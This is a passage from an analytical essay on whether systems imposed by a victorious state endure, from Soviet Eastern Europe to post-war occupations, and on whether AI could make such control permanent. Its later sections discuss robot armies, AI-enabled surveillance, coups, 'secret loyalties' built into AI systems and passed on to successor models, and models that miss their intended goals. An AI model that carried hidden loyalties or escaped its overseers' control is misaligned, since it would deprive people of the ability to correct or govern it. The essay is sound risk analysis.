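By 1981 Moscow was less willing to use force. When the Solidarity trade union threatened communist rule in Poland, Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told Soviet leaders that they should not send troops even if Solidarity took over. Instead, the Polish general Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law that December. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations every country should be free to choose its system, and announced he would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe.

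In June 1989 Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Polish senate, and in August a non-communist became prime minister. The Soviet Union did nothing to stop this. It still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany when the Berlin Wall opened that November. By early 1990 the ruling parties in all six countries had lost power or given up their monopoly on it.

Between 1949 and 1988 the six governments existed for a combined 240 years, and only Hungary's collapsed, for less than two weeks. Someone calculating the risk of collapse at the end of 1988 would have put it at about 0.4 per cent a year for each government and missed what was coming. All six depended on one decision in Moscow, so when that decision changed they were all in danger at once. An imposed system's past stability is a poor guide to its future if its patron has never seriously considered letting it go.

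Moscow's decision was one of several causes. Soviet troops had left Romania in 1958, and its government fell in December 1989 when the army changed sides. Albania and Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow long before, yet their communist systems also collapsed within about two years of Poland's. All these countries had failing economies and publics that could see their neighbours' governments giving way. The Soviet army had protected its clients against such pressures before, but it did not in 1989.

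Soviet support could keep a client in power even without troops. When the Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989, many people expected President Mohammad Najibullah to fall within months. He held on for three years and fell after Moscow stopped sending money, weapons and fuel. *Why Nation-Building Fails in Mid-Course After U.S. Intervention* (Pei, Amin and Garz, 2004) similarly argues that lasting success in American nation-building depends on Washington's willingness to keep enforcing the rules it has set, and cites Haiti. American troops restored the country's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1994, but he lost power again in February 2004.

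### Systems that no longer need their patron

Lake's dilemma continues for decades after a system is imposed. A loyal client needs constant support, while a client that can survive without its patron is more secure but can refuse the patron's demands. West Germans came to run their post-war institutions as their own, and in August 1990 East Germany's freely elected parliament voted to join West Germany. In 2003 Germany opposed the American invasion of Iraq. The United States had pressed Japan, whose constitution Americans had drafted, to raise an army of at least 325,000 in 1953, and Japan offered 180,000. Both governments could refuse because their survival depended on their own voters, officials and police, and Washington could not remove them without attacking a democracy it had helped to create.

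Both countries remained American allies and still host American bases, so the United States kept considerable influence, though it did not decide who governed. A victor that wanted only a peaceful democracy might be happy with this, but one that wanted obedience would not.

The same thing happened among communist states. Yugoslavia's communists had won power largely with their own army, and when Stalin tried to make them obey him in 1948, they refused and survived, with American aid from 1949. Levitsky and Way write that all the communist regimes that survived into this century came out of violent revolution. North Korea does not fit this claim well, since the Soviet army installed its government and Levitsky and Way do not list it as a revolutionary regime. It outlived the Soviet Union, but by then it had its own army and police and had been ignoring Moscow's wishes for decades.

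*Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) covers 107 occupations since 1789. Only 26 of them produced new constitutions during the occupation or within two years of its end. These constitutions had an expected life of 13 years, compared with about 17 for constitutions in general. Excluding the years under occupation, their expected life was only five years.

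Those constitutions also resembled the occupied country's previous constitution more than the occupier's. Elkins and colleagues compared pairs of constitutions by whether each covered the same 112 topics. An occupation constitution matched the occupier's on 75 per cent of them, only slightly more than the 70 per cent for any two countries, but matched the country's own previous constitution on 80 per cent. Japan's matched the imperial constitution of 1889 on 81 per cent. The measure ignores what each document says about a topic, so it understates the change in Japan, where the emperor had been sovereign and became a symbol. Because occupied countries have usually just lost a war, their constitutions might have been short-lived whoever wrote them.

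### Whether people can come to accept foreign rule

Local ownership may not be necessary if foreigners govern well. In *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015), the sociologist Michael Hechter argues that people can accept foreign rulers who are both effective and fair. Effective rulers deliver a growing economy and public services that suit local culture, and fair ones follow proper procedures. His cases include medieval Genoa, whose feuding families brought in an outsider to govern them, and Taiwan and Korea under Japanese rule. Nationalist resistance was weaker in Taiwan than in Korea, which Hechter and two colleagues attribute to fairer government and better opportunities for the local elite.

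Taiwan was still a colony, and Japan had to give it up in 1945 because it was defeated in the Second World War. Local acceptance can protect a foreign ruler against revolt, but not against military defeat or a change of policy in the ruler's own country. The outsiders who governed Genoa differed even more from conquerors, because the city chose them and could dismiss them.

Hechter thinks good foreign government is uncommon. In the conclusion to *Alien Rule*, he writes that occupiers usually come to exploit a country and do not plan to stay long, so they see little point in investing in government that would please the public. Such rulers do not win legitimacy and eventually meet resistance, especially if their invasion wrecked the country's infrastructure.

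AI could make people more or less likely to accept an imposed system. It could make honest courts and good services much cheaper, and a bloodless victory would leave power stations intact. A victor that expected to stay permanently would also have more reason to invest. But a victor with cheap, reliable force would have less need for public support, and one that replaced local officials with machines would remove the kind of opportunities that helped reconcile Taiwan's elite to Japanese rule.

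### The argument that AI could make control permanent

Levitsky and Way identify three main ways in which autocracies fall: elites defect, soldiers stage a coup, or crowds overwhelm the government. Revolutionary regimes resist all three because the wars that follow a revolution leave them with a united leadership, a loyal army and police, and no rival organisations. Those advantages have usually come from years of fighting, often against foreigners, which makes them especially hard for a foreign power to give to a client.

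AI might give an imposed government loyal security forces without a revolution, just as it could free a ruler at home from depending on soldiers and officials. Soldiers in Hungary in 1956 and Romania in 1989 did not defend their governments, but an army of obedient machines would. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also imagines AI systems assessing every citizen for dissent with almost perfect lie detection.

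AI systems could also outlast any human ruler without changing their goals, which would prevent gradual change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that an AI system could preserve a constitution's original meaning and settle every later dispute about it. The article compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to give a final ruling whenever Americans disagreed about their constitution.

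Soviet history gives this argument some support. The East German uprising came three months after Stalin's death, and Gorbachev took power in March 1985 after three elderly leaders had died in 28 months. If Soviet leaders in 1989 had still been as determined to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in line as Leonid Brezhnev was in 1968, they would probably have sent in tanks.

The argument remains an extrapolation, as some of its supporters admit. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky says the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years is one of the weakest parts of his case, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote a longer analysis with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. But a claim about 40 years needs much less, since it would be enough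 for the machines to stay loyal, the victor to stay committed and its rivals to stay behind for that long.

### Changes of mind in the controlling state

Even with perfect policing in the defeated country, the victor's domestic politics could lead it to abandon the imposed system. Suppose AI cut the yearly risk of a successful revolt or coup to 0.2 per cent, but the controlling state had a 2 per cent chance each year of abandoning the system. The system would have about a 41 per cent chance of lasting 40 years, compared with 92 per cent if revolts and coups were the only risk. Eliminating revolts and coups completely would raise the chance only from 41 to 45 per cent.

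The 2 per cent is hypothetical, and some commitments last longer than others. The United States has defended South Korea since 1950 but abandoned governments in Saigon and Kabul. It took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and no rebellion forced it out. In 1934 Congress passed a law promising independence, partly because American farmers wanted to keep out Philippine sugar and trade unions wanted to keep out Filipino workers. The islands became independent in 1946.

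Cheap machines would remove one common reason for withdrawing, which is the spending and soldiers' deaths that control requires. A dominant state would also face less of the pressure that Gorbachev faced. He wanted loans and arms agreements from the West and would have lost them by sending in the tanks. The remaining reason to withdraw would be that the state's public or a leader came to think the control was wrong. In a democracy, any election could bring in a government that thought so, and it might need only to switch the machines off.

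A victorious state could try to keep itself from changing its mind by making its policy impossible to reverse. But if American voters could never reverse a policy towards China, they would have lost control over part of their own government. A permanent dictatorship in the victor's own country would prevent a change of mind more reliably, and Davidson and colleagues fear that a small group could use AI to establish one. Permanent control abroad therefore fits an autocratic victor better than a democratic one.

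### Rivals and the command of the machines

An imposed system would also become less secure if another state caught up with the victor. That state could arm the defeated country's opposition, attack the machines, or protect a client that wanted to break away, as American aid helped Yugoslavia do. But Davidson and colleagues note that states might sign treaties not to interfere with one another and use AI to make those treaties permanent. Without such a treaty, a victor would have to hold its lead for as long as it wanted control. The American atomic monopoly lasted only four years, and the American lead in AI models has so far been a matter of months.

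The forces that hold down a foreign country can threaten the government that sent them. In May 1958 French officers in Algeria, fearing Paris would give up the colony, seized power in Algiers, took Corsica and prepared to land paratroopers near the capital. Parliament brought Charles de Gaulle back to power to avoid a civil war. When he moved towards Algerian independence, four retired generals led another revolt in April 1961. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

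Obedient machines would have followed whoever held the codes, which would have helped de Gaulle if the codes were in Paris and the generals if they were in Algiers. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so control of part of a robot army might be enough. They also describe "secret loyalties", in which the head of an AI company, or a foreign government, builds hidden obedience into a system. That system could then help design its successors and pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems. A robot army policing a defeated great power would be an obvious target.

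The machines might also obey no one if their developers failed to give them the intended goals. Copies of one model would probably share the same flaw, so they could fail everywhere at once. Human garrisons rarely fail all at once, because each soldier decides separately whether to obey.

Engineers would struggle to let the victor change the orders of the machines enforcing an imposed system while keeping everyone else from doing so. If the victor's leaders can change the orders, a new leader, a thief or a plotter may be able to change them too. If nobody can, as with the chips in *AI 2027* that run only the treaty-enforcing AI, the imposed system may last, but the victor no longer controls it. Later governments would be bound by the machines' interpretation of their original orders, even if those orders no longer served the victor's interests.
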